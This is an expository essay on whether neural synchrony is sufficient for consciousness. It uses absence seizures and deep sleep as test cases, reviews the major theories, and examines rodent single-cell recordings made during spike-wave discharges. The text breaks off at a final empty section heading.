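# Seizures, deep sleep and the claim that neural synchrony is enough for consciousness

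## Neural synchrony and the theories that link it to consciousness

Neural synchrony is a consistent timing relation between the activity of two or more neurons or brain regions. Since about 1990, several neuroscientists have proposed that it helps produce consciousness. Consciousness here means having any experience at all, which differs from reacting to stimuli and from remembering the experience later. The proposals grew out of the question of how cells scattered over the cortex, each responding to one feature of a visual scene, come to act as a unit.

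Absence seizures are hard to reconcile with such proposals. A child having one stops what she is doing, stares straight ahead and usually does not answer when someone speaks to her, then recovers some seconds later. During the seizure, electrodes on her scalp record very large, regular waves at about three a second, which neurologists call the spike-wave discharge. Tononi and Koch (2008), in *The Neural Correlates of Consciousness*, attribute these waves to large numbers of neurons repeatedly firing together and then falling silent together. If synchronous firing were enough for consciousness, the child should be conscious during the seizure, perhaps vividly so, but doctors judge that she is not. Deep sleep, the stage of non-REM sleep in which large slow waves dominate the recording, poses much the same difficulty.

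Whether seizures and deep sleep are real counterexamples depends on how synchronous the neurons are and at what time scale, whether experience has stopped, and what the theorists claimed. The answers also affect how exactly a brain emulation (a computer model meant to reproduce a particular brain's activity and, with it, that brain's mental functions) would have to copy the timing of its neurons.

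### Spikes, field potentials and the EEG

A neuron signals to other neurons with spikes, electrical pulses about a millisecond long that travel down its output fibre. Where the fibre meets another cell, each spike causes a small current across that cell's membrane, and this input current lasts from a few milliseconds to tens of milliseconds. A fine electrode in the tissue picks up both the spikes and the input currents. The fast part of its signal contains the spikes of the cells nearest the tip. The slow part, called the local field potential, is mostly the sum of the input currents of the many cells around the tip.

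Crick and Koch (1990), in *Towards a neurobiological theory of consciousness*, reproduced a simultaneous recording of the field potential and spikes in a cat's visual cortex. While a bar of light moved across the part of the visual field that the cells covered, the field potential oscillated at 35 to 45 cycles a second, and the spikes bunched near the most negative point of each wave. The field potential is thus a fair guide to when cells near the electrode are likely to fire, but it does not show which of them fire on a given cycle, or whether two of them fire within a millisecond of each other.

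Electrodes on the scalp record the electroencephalogram (EEG). Each electrode sums the activity of millions of cells across several square centimetres of cortex. Spikes contribute little to the EEG because they are too brief and too scattered to add up. The input currents of pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex, do add up because these cells lie side by side and point the same way.

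The size of the combined current depends on the timing of the individual currents. If N cells contribute equal currents, the total grows in proportion to N when the currents rise and fall together, but typically only with the square root of N when their timing is random, because most of them cancel. A million cells would produce a total of a million units in the first case and about a thousand in the second. If only ten thousand of those cells were aligned, their total would still be about ten times that of the other 990,000. A large EEG wave is therefore good evidence that the input currents of many cells are aligned, although stronger currents in each cell can also enlarge it.

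Input currents can add up to a large EEG wave even if they start slightly apart, and slower waves tolerate larger differences. One cycle of a three-per-second seizure wave takes 333 milliseconds, so currents that start 20 milliseconds apart still add almost perfectly. The slow waves of deep sleep tolerate even larger differences. Tononi and Koch attribute the size of these waves to an oscillation of one cycle a second or less that involves virtually every cortical neuron and is kept in step across regions by connections within the cortex. In each cycle the cells stay ready to fire for around a second, and two cells can spike at quite different moments in that time while the wave on the scalp stays large. The EEG of a seizure or of deep sleep therefore shows that input currents are synchronized over wide areas at a few cycles a second or less. Only electrodes inside the brain can show whether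 the spikes coincide to the millisecond.

### Oscillation, rate, rhythm and synchrony

People discussing brain waves often confuse four quantities: power, firing rate, rhythmicity and synchrony. An oscillation is a repeated rise and fall in one signal, and its power measures how large the swings are. A neuron's firing rate is the number of spikes it produces per second, and its rhythmicity is how evenly spaced those spikes are. Synchrony is a relation between at least two neurons or regions. Two cells that fire evenly, one at 40 spikes a second and the other at 43, drift in and out of step and have no lasting synchrony, while cells that always fire at the same irregular moments are perfectly synchronous.

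Researchers have had to insist that synchrony is distinct from rhythm and firing rate. Engel, Fries and colleagues (1999), in *Does Time Help to Understand Consciousness?*, rejected the label "40-Hz thesis" for their own view because signals without any rhythm can also be synchronous. They also cited experiments on insects in which a drug abolished synchrony without changing average firing rates, and impaired the animals' ability to tell stimuli apart. Fries, Roelfsema and colleagues (1997), in *Synchronization of oscillatory responses in visual cortex correlates with perception in interocular rivalry*, studied awake cats with a squint and reported the synchrony between cells separately from the regularity of their firing. An increase in the power of gamma oscillations (roughly 30 to 100 cycles a second) is weak evidence of synchrony between regions, because each region's oscillation can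 grow without any change in the timing between them.

A common measure of synchrony is the phase-locking value, a number from 0 to 1. To compute it, a researcher filters two signals so that only a narrow range of frequencies remains, and reads off the phase of each at many moments. The phase is the position within the cycle, written as an angle from 0 to 360 degrees. Subtracting one phase from the other gives a phase difference Δφ for each moment. The researcher then treats each difference as an arrow of length one pointing in that direction, and averages the arrows. The phase-locking value is the length of the average arrow:

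PLV = | (1/N) Σ exp(iΔφₙ) |

Suppose two electrodes are compared at only four moments. If the phase difference is 90 degrees every time, all four arrows point the same way and the value is 1, even though one signal always peaks a quarter of a cycle after the other. If the differences are 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, the arrows cancel and the value is 0. Differences of 0, 90, 0 and 90 degrees give 0.71. A constant delay therefore gives the same value as zero delay, and the size of the waves does not affect the result.

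Unrelated signals rarely score exactly 0 on this measure. Ten independent samples give about 0.28 on average by chance, and a hundred give about 0.09, so a raw value means little unless it is compared with values from shuffled data. In scalp recordings, one strong source can also reach two electrodes at once and produce a high value even when no two brain regions are interacting.

The biggest mistake, for the present question, is to overlook frequency. If two groups of neurons burst together with a random timing error of up to 20 milliseconds early or late, their phase-locking value is about 0.98 at three cycles a second, because the error is a small fraction of the cycle. At 40 cycles a second, where a whole cycle lasts 25 milliseconds, the same error gives a value of about 0.19. The same two groups can therefore be almost perfectly synchronous at the frequency of a seizure and barely synchronous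 in the gamma band, so a claim about synchrony cannot be checked if it names neither scale nor frequency. The same is true of claims about hypersynchrony, which means synchrony stronger or more widespread than in ordinary waking. Medical writers often use the word as another name for a seizure, but whether a seizure is hypersynchronous has to be measured.

### Necessary and sufficient conditions

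A condition is necessary for consciousness if consciousness never occurs without it, and sufficient if consciousness occurs whenever the condition is present. Oxygen in the blood is necessary for human consciousness but not sufficient, since people under general anaesthesia have plenty of it and are still unconscious. Finding a conscious brain without synchrony would show that synchrony is not necessary. Seizures and deep sleep can only provide evidence that synchrony is not sufficient, by showing that a brain can be synchronous without being conscious.

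A theorist may offer synchrony as a mechanism, a means by which the brain does something consciousness requires, or merely as a marker that reliably accompanies consciousness. The philosopher Valerie Hardcastle argued that the data from Engel and his colleagues show that synchrony indexes consciousness, but that it could still be a distant cause of consciousness or a reflection of some other process that produces it. Engel and his colleagues conceded that their experiment did not prove that synchrony plays a causal role. Proving this would require an experiment that abolishes synchrony without changing any other relevant feature of the neural activity, which they thought very unlikely to be feasible in vertebrates in the near future.

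Tononi and Koch define the neural correlates of consciousness as the minimal neuronal mechanisms that are jointly sufficient for a specific conscious percept. A mechanism can be part of such a set without being sufficient by itself. Someone can therefore hold that synchrony is part of the neural correlate of seeing a face without holding that synchrony among any neurons, in any state, is enough for an experience.

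### What four theories ask of synchrony

None of the four best-known theories that give synchrony a role in consciousness holds that synchrony alone is sufficient. Its role differs considerably from one theory to another.

Francis Crick and Christof Koch began with the fact that a friend's moving, talking face excites motion cells in one part of the cortex, colour cells in another and hearing cells in a third, while no single area has neurons that correspond to everything a person sees. They suggested that attention selects one place in the scene, and that feedback, perhaps through the thalamus (a relay structure deep in the brain), then makes the cells concerned with that place fire semi-synchronously at about 40 to 70 cycles a second. Spikes that arrive together affect a receiving cell more than the same number arriving at random, so the synchronous cells would stand out. Crick and Koch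 guessed that these cells would then switch on working memory, which holds the object for a few seconds. Synchrony is one part of this proposed mechanism, along with attention and memory, and they acknowledged that no experiments supported the step from oscillation to memory.

Crick and Koch did not claim that binding by synchrony was necessary for all awareness. They very tentatively allowed for a "fleeting awareness" without this kind of binding, to explain why the unattended part of a scene does not go blank. They also thought the essential features of consciousness were probably absent in slow-wave sleep and under deep anaesthesia. Most of the experiments they relied on used lightly anaesthetised cats whose state of awareness was unknown, though similar oscillations had been found in alert cats. If the anaesthetised cats experienced nothing, then these experiments had already shown synchrony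 at 40 cycles a second without consciousness, and such synchrony is not sufficient for it.

Wolf Singer, Andreas Engel and their colleagues gave synchrony itself a larger role. Shadlen and Movshon (1999) describe the group's "temporal binding hypothesis" as an extension of earlier ideas of Christoph von der Malsburg, who had proposed that cells responding to the same object signal this by firing at the same time. The standard illustration is a red square next to a green cross. Cells for red, green, square and cross are all active, and their firing rates alone do not show which colour goes with which shape. The timing can show this if the red and square cells fire together, and the green and cross cells fire together at other moments.

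Singer linked binding to consciousness in 1994, suggesting that perhaps only activity that is coherent enough crosses the threshold of awareness (quoted in Revonsuo and Newman, *Binding and Consciousness*, 1999). In 1999, Engel and colleagues proposed a mechanism in which neurons further along respond better to synchronous input, so that synchrony selects which signals get through. They wrote that synchrony "may be one of the necessary conditions" for awareness, that other factors may matter too, and that binding can apparently occur without consciousness, as when patients with damage to the visual cortex are influenced by stimuli they deny seeing. Two years later, Engel and Singer's *Temporal binding and the neural correlates of sensory awareness* (2001) again made a claim of necessity, stating that millisecond-precision synchrony "may be crucial for conscious processing".

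Tononi and Koch dispute the claim that synchrony is necessary for consciousness. They argue that an experience of pure darkness or pure blue has no separate features to bind, and so no apparent need for synchrony. Engel and colleagues had argued that conscious perception always includes awareness of some relation between its elements, and so always involves binding. They disagree about whether a structureless experience is possible, which would be hard to settle by recording neurons.

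In *Consciousness and complexity*, Giulio Tononi and Gerald Edelman (1998) started from general properties of experience and asked what kind of neural process could account for them. They proposed the dynamic core hypothesis. The core is a large, shifting set of neurons, mainly in the cortex and thalamus, that interact much more strongly with one another than with the rest of the brain. It must be integrated, so that it cannot be split without loss, and differentiated, so that it can enter a great many distinct states. Two-way signalling between distant areas holds the core together, and synchrony is one result of this signalling. Synchrony is therefore a sign of integration but not, by itself, of differentiation.

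Later researchers have used synchrony as a sign in this way. Neuroscience News' *Which Types of Brain Activity Support Conscious Experiences?* describes work in which a group including the neuroscientist Enzo Tagliazucchi drew a link between two brain regions whenever their activity was significantly synchronized. They then looked for the largest tightly coupled group that kept its identity while its member regions changed. On this approach, a brain locked into one unchanging pattern of synchrony would lack the changing membership that makes a core dynamic. Tononi and Koch are more skeptical still about synchrony as an ingredient of consciousness. They think some synchrony inevitably accompanies neural activity because the brain is so densely connected, and they point out that strong gamma synchrony occurs even in regions that probably contribute nothing directly to experience.

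The global neuronal workspace theory, which Stanislas Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and others developed from the psychologist Bernard Baars's work, identifies conscious access with broadcasting. On this theory, many specialised processes run unconsciously in parallel. A piece of information becomes conscious when a network of neurons with long-range connections, prominent in the frontal and parietal lobes, amplifies it, sustains it and makes it available to the other processes at once. On a common reading of the version that Dehaene and colleagues published in 2006, conscious perception requires synchrony over long distances, whereas unconscious perception involves only local coordination. Tononi and Koch report a brief burst of gamma phase locking across both hemispheres for words that people consciously saw, which fits this reading. In the theory, long-distance synchrony is a marker of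 broadcasting and possibly part of its mechanism. But a broadcast must have content, and distant regions can share a rhythm without passing on any particular piece of information.

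## The argument that synchrony is not sufficient

The case from seizures and deep sleep has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If synchrony is sufficient for consciousness, then every brain state with at least as much synchrony as ordinary waking is conscious.
2. Absence seizures and deep sleep have at least as much synchrony as ordinary waking.
3. People are not conscious during absence seizures and deep sleep.
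4. Therefore, synchrony is not sufficient for consciousness.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one premise. Premises 2 and 3 are stronger than necessary. A single state that is as synchronous as waking and involves no experience would be enough, so even if people turned out to have experiences throughout deep sleep, absence seizures could still support the conclusion.

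Premise 1 assumes, beyond the meaning of "sufficient", that synchrony produces consciousness whenever it reaches some threshold. If synchrony is what makes waking people conscious, their brains must reach that threshold. Any state with at least as much synchrony then reaches it too, and should be conscious. A theorist could put the threshold higher than waking brains ever reach, but then synchrony would not explain ordinary consciousness. A more serious alternative is that consciousness needs a moderate amount of synchrony and too much destroys it. If so, premise 1 is false and seizures are no objection. But defenders of this view must explain the upper limit, and their explanation will probably involve something besides synchrony, such as how many distinct states the brain can still enter.

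### Who has made the argument

In a closely related argument, Tononi (2005) pointed out in *Consciousness, information integration, and the brain* that consciousness is much reduced in deep sleep and in generalized seizures, which involve both sides of the brain, although neural activity is as high as in waking or higher. Three years later, Tononi and Koch reasoned in the same way. Since most of the cortex remains active in these states, they thought it natural to suppose that consciousness depends on something about the activity besides its level. They considered synchrony as one candidate, and then used seizures to argue against it as well.

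Their version of the argument is one sentence long and does not mention deep sleep. They argue that if most neurons in the cortex became active hypersynchronously, as they believe happens in generalized seizures, binding should be maximal, yet "consciousness vanishes rather than become more vivid". Koch had proposed the 40-cycle theory with Crick eighteen years earlier, so one of its originators was now arguing against a simple version of it.

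The New York Times (2010) paraphrased Tononi as saying that if synchronization were the key to consciousness, seizures should make people "hyperconscious instead of unconscious". This prediction assumes that more synchrony always brings more consciousness, which is a stronger claim than premise 1. If synchrony only has to pass a threshold, people should be ordinarily conscious during a seizure. The argument doesn't need the stronger assumption, because people should be conscious in either case.

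Some later papers make stronger claims. *Consciousness in humans and non-human animals* (Boly, Seth and colleagues, 2013) suggests that hypersynchrony may cause the loss of consciousness in epilepsy by making neurons' activity less differentiated. *Decoding the circuitry of consciousness* (Modolo, Hassan and colleagues, 2020) says that synchrony across the whole brain carries little information and is incompatible with conscious processes, with seizures as the example. The three premises do not support these causal claims. If a child with highly synchronous brain activity were unconscious for some unrelated reason, synchrony would still be insufficient for consciousness, even though it had not caused the child's unconsciousness.

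### Whether the synchrony is of the right kind

The argument is valid only if "synchrony" means the same thing in premises 1 and 2. Crick and Koch meant synchrony in the gamma band, at about 40 to 70 cycles a second, among the neurons that respond to the attended object. The EEG of an absence seizure shows synchrony at about three cycles a second. Since a brain can have either kind without the other, the seizure waves do not by themselves refute a theory about gamma synchrony.

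The slow waves might even accompany a loss of gamma synchrony. A gamma theorist would then predict that the child loses consciousness, and the seizure would support the theory. The argument therefore depends on what happens in the gamma band, but Tononi and Koch acknowledged that human studies were inconsistent on whether gamma synchrony vanishes in early non-REM sleep, under anaesthesia or during seizures.

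Synchrony can also increase under anaesthesia, at frequencies closer to those Crick and Koch proposed. Tononi and Koch cite experiments in which gamma synchrony increased when anaesthetised rats lost the righting reflex, the ability to turn back onto their feet. Researchers treat this loss as roughly equivalent to losing consciousness. Boly and colleagues cite human studies that link loss of consciousness under anaesthesia to increased synchrony between frontal and parietal areas, at 15 to 25 and 25 to 40 cycles a second. These results are evidence against the claim that gamma synchrony between regions is sufficient for consciousness. They are weaker evidence against Crick and Koch's proposal, because the frequencies in the human studies only just reach the range they proposed, and synchrony between whole regions does not establish synchrony among the cells that respond to one object.

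The number of participating cells matters too. Tononi and Koch describe a seizure as maximal binding, which assumes that binding increases as more cells fire together. But if all the cells for the red square and the green cross fired at once, their timing would no longer show which colour goes with which shape. A defender of temporal binding can therefore reply that a seizure abolishes binding. This is a good reply, but it replaces the claim that synchrony as such is sufficient with a claim about synchrony between the right cells.

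O Nualláin and Doris (2014) respond, in *Why Tononi Is Wrong*, that seizures are not especially synchronous. They analysed recordings from 64 electrodes placed directly on one patient's brain, using principal component analysis. This method finds the single waveform that, scaled for each electrode, accounts for the most variation in the recordings. If all the signals rise and fall together, one waveform accounts for nearly all the variation. The best-fitting waveform accounted for 97 per cent of the variation in sleep, 93 per cent in waking and just under 64 per cent in the seizure. When they compared the signals by a method that allows for stretching in time, the signals again differed most in the seizure and least in sleep.

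This is weak evidence about absence seizures. The authors do not name the type of seizure. The waves of an absence seizure are very large, but the printed figures imply that the total variance of the seizure recording was only about a sixth of the waking recording's. They also did not separate the frequencies, so large, slow swings could have dominated the result. A signal common to all electrodes could also have inflated the waking figure. Their sleep result weakly favours premise 2, since the electrodes were most alike during sleep.

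### Sufficient alone, or sufficient in an otherwise normal brain

"Sufficient" is also ambiguous. It could mean that synchrony produces consciousness whatever else the brain is doing, or only that it does so when the rest of the brain is working as it does in a waking person.

Crick and Koch's view was closer to the weaker claim. In 1990, they compared the midbrain system that keeps the cortex active to the electrical supply of a television set, which is necessary but is not the set's characteristic part. Crick and Koch (2003) again set aside such "enabling factors" and asked what kind of neural activity produces each aspect of an experience, such as the colour or shape of an object.

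A single unconscious brain with the right kind of synchrony refutes the claim that synchrony alone is sufficient for consciousness. Someone who claims only that synchrony is sufficient in an otherwise normal brain can answer that brains in seizures and deep sleep are abnormal in other ways. Neuronal silence, a failing thalamus and blocked input are the obvious explanations for the loss of consciousness.

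Tononi and Koch describe the down state of deep sleep as a complete halt in synaptic activity that can last a tenth of a second or more, and in an absence seizure large numbers of neurons fall silent in every cycle. Perhaps consciousness requires firing without such interruptions. This is more plausible for seizures, in which the silences come about three times a second, than for deep sleep, in which cortical cells fire at waking rates for around a second at a time, often in the gamma range. Crick and Koch guessed in 1990 that becoming conscious of something straightforward takes between 50 and 250 milliseconds. If so, each of these periods of firing, or up states, lasts long enough for a short experience, and a defender of the sufficiency claim would have to say what else is missing. In seizures, the silence is itself part of the synchrony, because cells that fire in synchronized bursts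 also stop together. A defender who blames the silence therefore concedes that this kind of synchrony removes something consciousness needs.

The thalamus is a better candidate. According to Tononi and Koch, activity in the medial thalamus and upper brainstem is abnormally high in all seizures that impair consciousness. They also describe an experiment in which rats under an anaesthetic dose of sevoflurane woke when researchers injected a minute amount of a nicotine-like drug into one part of the thalamus. But they also cite a patient who had electrodes in the thalamus during anaesthesia. The cortical EEG changed dramatically when the patient lost consciousness, while the thalamic signal changed little for almost ten minutes. They conclude that deactivating the cortex is enough to abolish consciousness. This does not settle what happens in seizures, where cortical activity changes as well,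 and Tononi and Koch say it is unclear which of the affected areas matter. A defender of the synchrony claim can therefore still attribute the loss of consciousness in seizures to the thalamus.

Blocked input is a less convincing explanation. Modolo and colleagues say that in deep sleep, the slow rhythm that the cortex and thalamus share stops signals from deeper structures reaching the cortex. But dreaming people are almost completely cut off from their surroundings and still have vivid experiences. A lack of sensory input could explain why a sleeper does not react to a voice, but not, by itself, why she would experience nothing.

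The problem with these defences is that nobody can test the claim that synchrony is sufficient in an otherwise normal brain until its defender lists what a normal brain includes. Until then, the defender can dismiss any unconscious patient with synchronous neurons as abnormal in some unknown way. Such a list would make the claim testable, but synchrony would then be only one of several things that together produce consciousness. Boly and colleagues distinguish the level of consciousness from its contents, and suggest that gamma synchrony may not be key to sustaining the level but may help to encode some of the contents. If they are right, synchrony affects what a person experiences once other mechanisms have made experience possible, so it is unsurprising that neurons can be synchronous in an unconscious brain.

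### The straw-man objection

It is unclear who has claimed that synchrony alone is sufficient for consciousness. Singer's and Engel's statements about awareness are most naturally read as claims that synchrony is necessary. The New York Times attributed to "some researchers" the view that synchronization across the brain causes consciousness, but did not name them.

The best evidence that someone thought synchrony was sufficient is a retraction by Crick and Koch. In 2003, they wrote that they "no longer think" synchronized firing is "a sufficient condition for the NCC", the neural correlate of consciousness, and cited their own 1990 paper. But in that paper they had also written that consciousness "depends crucially on some form of rather short-term memory", so their earlier view is easier to understand as a claim about an otherwise normal brain. If the oscillations switch on working memory,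 as they had guessed, synchrony could be enough in a brain with an intact memory mechanism, but it would not follow that synchrony is enough in a child having a seizure.

Seizures and sleep were not among their reasons for changing their minds either. By 2003 they thought that groups of neurons, which they called coalitions, compete to determine what a person is conscious of, and that synchrony helps a new coalition compete with its rivals. A single bar in an otherwise empty scene has few rivals, so the neurons that respond to it may not need to synchronize. A coalition that has already won may also stay active for a time without synchrony. Oddly, both are examples of consciousness without synchrony, so they are evidence that synchrony is not necessary and have little bearing on whether it is sufficient.

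The claim that synchrony alone is enough for consciousness may have become a target because of the shorthand used for Crick and Koch's theory. The talk *On the Search for the Neural Correlate of Consciousness* refers to one of the most famous proposals in the field as their suggestion about 40-hertz oscillations. A reader who knows the theory only by this label could easily suppose that Crick and Koch thought the oscillations were sufficient for consciousness.

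I think the straw-man objection is therefore mostly right about the history, but the argument is still useful.

The argument rules out synchrony as a test for consciousness, so strong synchrony in an unresponsive patient or a brain emulation would not show that anyone is having an experience. Theorists who give synchrony a role must also say what else has to be present. Whatever they add must be present in waking and missing in seizures and deep sleep, or the same counterexamples will apply to the revised theory.

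The argument gives no reason to doubt that synchrony is necessary, since it includes no example of a conscious brain without synchrony. Tononi and Koch write that there can apparently be synchrony without consciousness, "though perhaps not consciousness without synchrony", at least in mammals.

### What evidence each premise needs

Recordings cannot establish premise 1, because it depends on what a theorist is claiming. No recording can count against the claim until the theorist specifies the frequency of the synchrony, the cells or regions involved, whether there can be too much synchrony, and what else the brain must be doing.

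To test premise 2, researchers need to compare synchrony in the same brain during waking and during a seizure or deep sleep, using the same electrodes, frequency band and measure. A high value during a seizure means little if the waking value is just as high. If the theory concerns millisecond timing between cells, the electrodes must also record spikes from inside the brain.

Premise 3 requires evidence about experience, since a patient who does not answer may be unable to respond, and one who later reports nothing may have forgotten. This evidence must come from the same episodes as the measurements of synchrony. Tononi and Koch note that unresponsiveness varies greatly between patients and even between one patient's seizures, and that some patients go on tapping or counting. Researchers who compare only averages could therefore combine very synchronous seizures in which patients stayed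 conscious with less synchronous ones in which they lost consciousness, and find a counterexample where none exists. Comparing individual seizures avoids this mistake and can also show whether those that abolish awareness are more synchronous than those that spare it.

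## How synchronous the brain is during an absence seizure

Most of what neuroscientists know about single cells in absence seizures comes from rats and mice, because researchers cannot study children's seizures with fine electrodes inside the brain. Several rodent strains have spontaneous spike-wave discharges, during which the animals stop moving. *Clinical and experimental insight into pathophysiology, comorbidity and therapy of absence seizures* (Crunelli, Lőrincz and colleagues, 2020) gives their frequency as 5 to 11 cycles a second, compared with 2.5 to 4 in children. Each cycle has a sharp deflection, the EEG spike, and a slower one, the wave. The EEG spike lasts tens of milliseconds and comes from the input currents of a great many cells, unlike the spike of a single neuron, which lasts about a millisecond.

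### How the cortex and thalamus produce the discharge

Three groups of cells do most of the work. Pyramidal cells in the deep layers of the cortex send excitatory fibres to the thalamus, and relay cells in the thalamus excite the cortex in return. A thin sheet of cells around the thalamus, the reticular nucleus, inhibits the relay cells. On the account that Crunelli and colleagues favour, a cycle runs roughly like this:

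1. Pyramidal cells in the cortex fire close together in time, around the moment of the EEG spike.
2. Their fibres excite both the relay cells and the reticular cells. The connections to the reticular cells are stronger, and many reticular cells respond with a rapid burst of spikes.
3. The bursts inhibit the relay cells, which have only a brief moment near the EEG spike in which to fire. Their short volley excites the cortex.
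4. During the wave, most pyramidal and relay cells fire less than in waking, or not at all. Then the cortical cells fire again and the next cycle begins.

*From Physiology to Pathology of Cortico-Thalamo-Cortical Oscillations* describes the EEG spike as a period of excitation in the cortico-thalamo-cortical network and the wave as a period of silence. But in *Midline thalamic neurons show early hypersynchrony during absence seizures in mouse models*, Dulko, Kilianski and colleagues (2026) found that reticular cells fired mostly after the spike, during the wave.

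Researchers disagree about what keeps the cycle going. Experiments on slices of thalamus suggested that relay and reticular cells could produce the rhythm by themselves, with each relay cell firing a rebound burst as it recovered from inhibition. These bursts depend on a type of calcium channel. Crunelli and colleagues report that a drug that blocks this channel greatly reduced seizures in rats when injected into the reticular nucleus or the part of the cortex where the seizures begin. It had no effect in the relay nucleus for touch, so rebound bursts there cannot be essential. *Interpretable Machine Learning Identifies an Emergent Absence Seizure Mechanism* still lists rebound firing as a possible step in the loop.

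Researchers also disagree about where the seizure starts. Crunelli and colleagues think it starts in the cortex, which leads for about the first half second, after which either the cortex or the thalamus may lead on a given cycle. But Dulko and colleagues found synchronized firing in parts of the thalamus up to half a second before the discharge appeared at the surface of the motor cortex. They could also start seizures by stimulating the middle of the thalamus six times a second, and stop them by stimulating it a hundred times a second.

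### What cells do in awake rats

*Decreased but diverse activity of cortical and thalamic neurons* (McCafferty, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2023) provides the most detailed comparison of behaviour and firing. The experiments used awake rats from a strain bred for frequent absence seizures. Fourteen rats learned to lick a spout within ten seconds of a tone to get sugar water. Loud or frequent tones prevented or interrupted the seizures, so the experimenters made the tone quiet and left at least two and a half minutes between most tones.

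The rats responded to 88.2 per cent of tones between seizures and to 0.4 per cent during them. Just after a seizure they responded to 78.2 per cent, which did not differ significantly from the rate between seizures. These figures show that the rats were unresponsive during seizures, but not whether they were also without experience.

Firing fell during the seizures. The average rate of the cortical cells went from 4.5 to 3.5 spikes a second, and that of the thalamic cells from 13.2 to 9.1. Cells fired more than usual around the EEG spike and less than usual during the wave, and the second effect was larger. McCafferty and colleagues express the change in firing rate as

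ΔS = (PS − TD) × F

where PS is the number of extra spikes per cycle around the EEG spike, TD is the number of missing spikes per cycle during the wave, and F is the number of cycles a second. At seven cycles a second, a fall of one spike a second means that the average cortical cell lost about 0.14 spikes per cycle more than it gained. The average cortical cell also fired only about one spike for every two cycles, so it must have been silent in at least half of them.

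The averages hide large differences between cells, which fell into four groups:

| Change in firing during the seizure | Cortical cells | Thalamic cells |
|---|---|---|
| Lower throughout | 37% | 47% |
| Higher throughout | 9% | 4% |
| Brief peak at the start, then back to normal | 28% | 17% |
| No obvious change | 26% | 32% |

Rhythmicity rose in all four groups. McCafferty and colleagues measured it by dividing the average gap between a cell's spikes by the standard deviation of the gaps, so more evenly spaced spikes give a higher score. The average score rose from 0.53 to 0.85 in the cortex and from 0.42 to 0.70 in the thalamus. A cell firing at random moments would score about 1, so even during seizures the typical cell's spikes were far from evenly spaced. Skipped cycles are one likely reason, since they make some gaps much longer than others.

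### Why locking to the EEG is not pairwise synchrony

Rhythmicity describes a single cell's firing, and locking describes how a cell's firing relates to the EEG spike, so neither compares one neuron with another. Locking limits when two cells can fire together, but two cells locked to the spike can still fire on different cycles.

Even when two cells are both perfectly locked to the EEG spike, the correlation between their spike counts depends on whether they fire on the same cycles. Suppose each cycle lasts 180 milliseconds and each cell fires one spike on half of the cycles, always within the same 30 milliseconds around the EEG spike. A researcher counts each cell's spikes in consecutive 30-millisecond bins and correlates the two lists of counts. The correlation is 1 if the cells always fire on the same cycles, about 0.45 if each cell's cycles are random and independent of the other's,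 and −0.09 if the cells strictly alternate.

Loose locking to the EEG implies even less about whether two cells fire in time with each other. Researchers often measure a cell's locking by its vector strength, which they calculate like the phase-locking value, except that each arrow represents the point in the EEG cycle at which the cell fired. If two cells are locked to the EEG but their timing errors are independent, the phase-locking value between them is the product of their vector strengths. Two cells with vector strengths of 0.2 would therefore have a phase-locking value of only 0.04 with each other.

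### Less synchrony in the visual cortex of mice

Meyer, Maheshwari and colleagues (2018), in *Asynchronous suppression of visual cortex during absence seizures in stargazer mice*, compared pairs of cells and found less synchrony during seizures than between seizures. Stargazer mice carry a mutation that gives them frequent absence seizures. The experimenters made neurons produce a protein that glows more brightly when calcium enters the cell, which happens when the cell fires. They watched 1,366 of these neurons through a microscope while the mice were awake.

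About 82 per cent of the cells were less active during seizures, 6 per cent were more active and 12 per cent did not change. The average correlation between pairs of cells fell from 0.16 to 0.09. Low activity can reduce a correlation for mathematical reasons, so the experimenters shifted the cells' recordings relative to each other to estimate the correlation expected by chance, and subtracted it. They still found a fall, including in two mice after they excluded periods of running, which might have raised the correlations in the intervals between seizures.

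They then used electrodes to record 16 cells more precisely, and compared the timing of 13,131 neuronal spikes with that of the EEG spikes. Only two of the 16 cells tended to fire around the EEG spike. On average, a cell had about an 18 per cent chance of firing within 20 milliseconds of an EEG spike.

These results count against premise 2 in the visual cortex, the source of the recordings behind the binding theories. If visual cells become less synchronous during a seizure, a defender of those theories can say that the animal stops seeing because the cells no longer fire together.

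### Why the recordings disagree

Newer recordings make it unlikely that the difference between rats and mice explains the conflict. Dulko and colleagues recorded about 2,000 neurons in stargazer mice and one other mouse strain. They counted spikes in 25-millisecond bins and found that correlations between cells in the same structure generally rose during seizures, most in the thalamus. In the other strain, using 50-millisecond bins, average correlations also rose between every pair of structures they compared. Differences in firing rate explained only about 7 per cent of the variation in correlation.

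The region recorded is a better explanation. *Consciousness and epilepsy* (Blumenfeld, 2005) describes rodent recordings in which the discharges were largest at the front of the cortex and mostly spared the visual areas at the back and the part of the thalamus that supplies them. McCafferty and colleagues recorded from the somatosensory cortex, which is heavily involved in the discharges. The depth of the cells may also matter. The rat recordings came from the deep layers that project to the thalamus, while the 16 cells that Meyer and colleagues recorded with electrodes were in the upper layers.

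The imaging method could also have hidden some of the synchrony. Meyer and colleagues analysed their images in bins of 200 milliseconds, slightly longer than one seizure cycle. In the example of two perfectly locked cells that fire on independent cycles, lengthening the bins from 30 milliseconds to one full cycle reduces the correlation from 0.45 to zero. Long bins can therefore explain why the experimenters saw no rise in correlation, but not why it fell. The fall suggests that the visual cells lost some of the slower shared changes in activity that occur in waking, which could happen whether or not their spikes became better aligned within each cycle.

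Long bins cannot explain the electrode results, but those results come from only 16 cells. The experimenters tested for locking by checking whether the spike times followed a bell curve, which is an insensitive test for a weak preference for one part of a cycle. Neither of their two EEG electrodes was directly above the cells. One was over the somatosensory cortex, and the other was over the visual cortex of the opposite hemisphere.

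Even where seizures begin, cells differ greatly in how closely their firing follows the EEG. Sere, Nagy and colleagues recorded 52 neurons from the somatosensory cortex of rats and the motor cortex of stargazer mice (*Heterogeneity of ictal firing during generalized seizures in the awake cortex*, 2026). All the pyramidal cells showed some locking to the EEG cycle. Vector strength, a measure of this locking, was 0.59 for those that fired more during seizures but only about 0.2 for the others. Some inhibitory cells fired very fast with almost no preference for any part of the cycle.

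If spike times follow a bell curve, a vector strength of 0.59 at seven cycles a second corresponds to a standard deviation of about 23 milliseconds, nearly as long as a whole gamma cycle. Even the best-locked group was therefore imprecise by the standards of the binding theories.

These results suggest that spikes become more synchronous at the frequency of the seizure in the thalamus and in the cortical areas most involved, though the visual cortex may be an exception. Researchers could test this directly by recording the visual and somatosensory cortex of the same stargazer mice, with the same electrodes and 25-millisecond bins.

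### How the EEG can be synchronous when the cells are not

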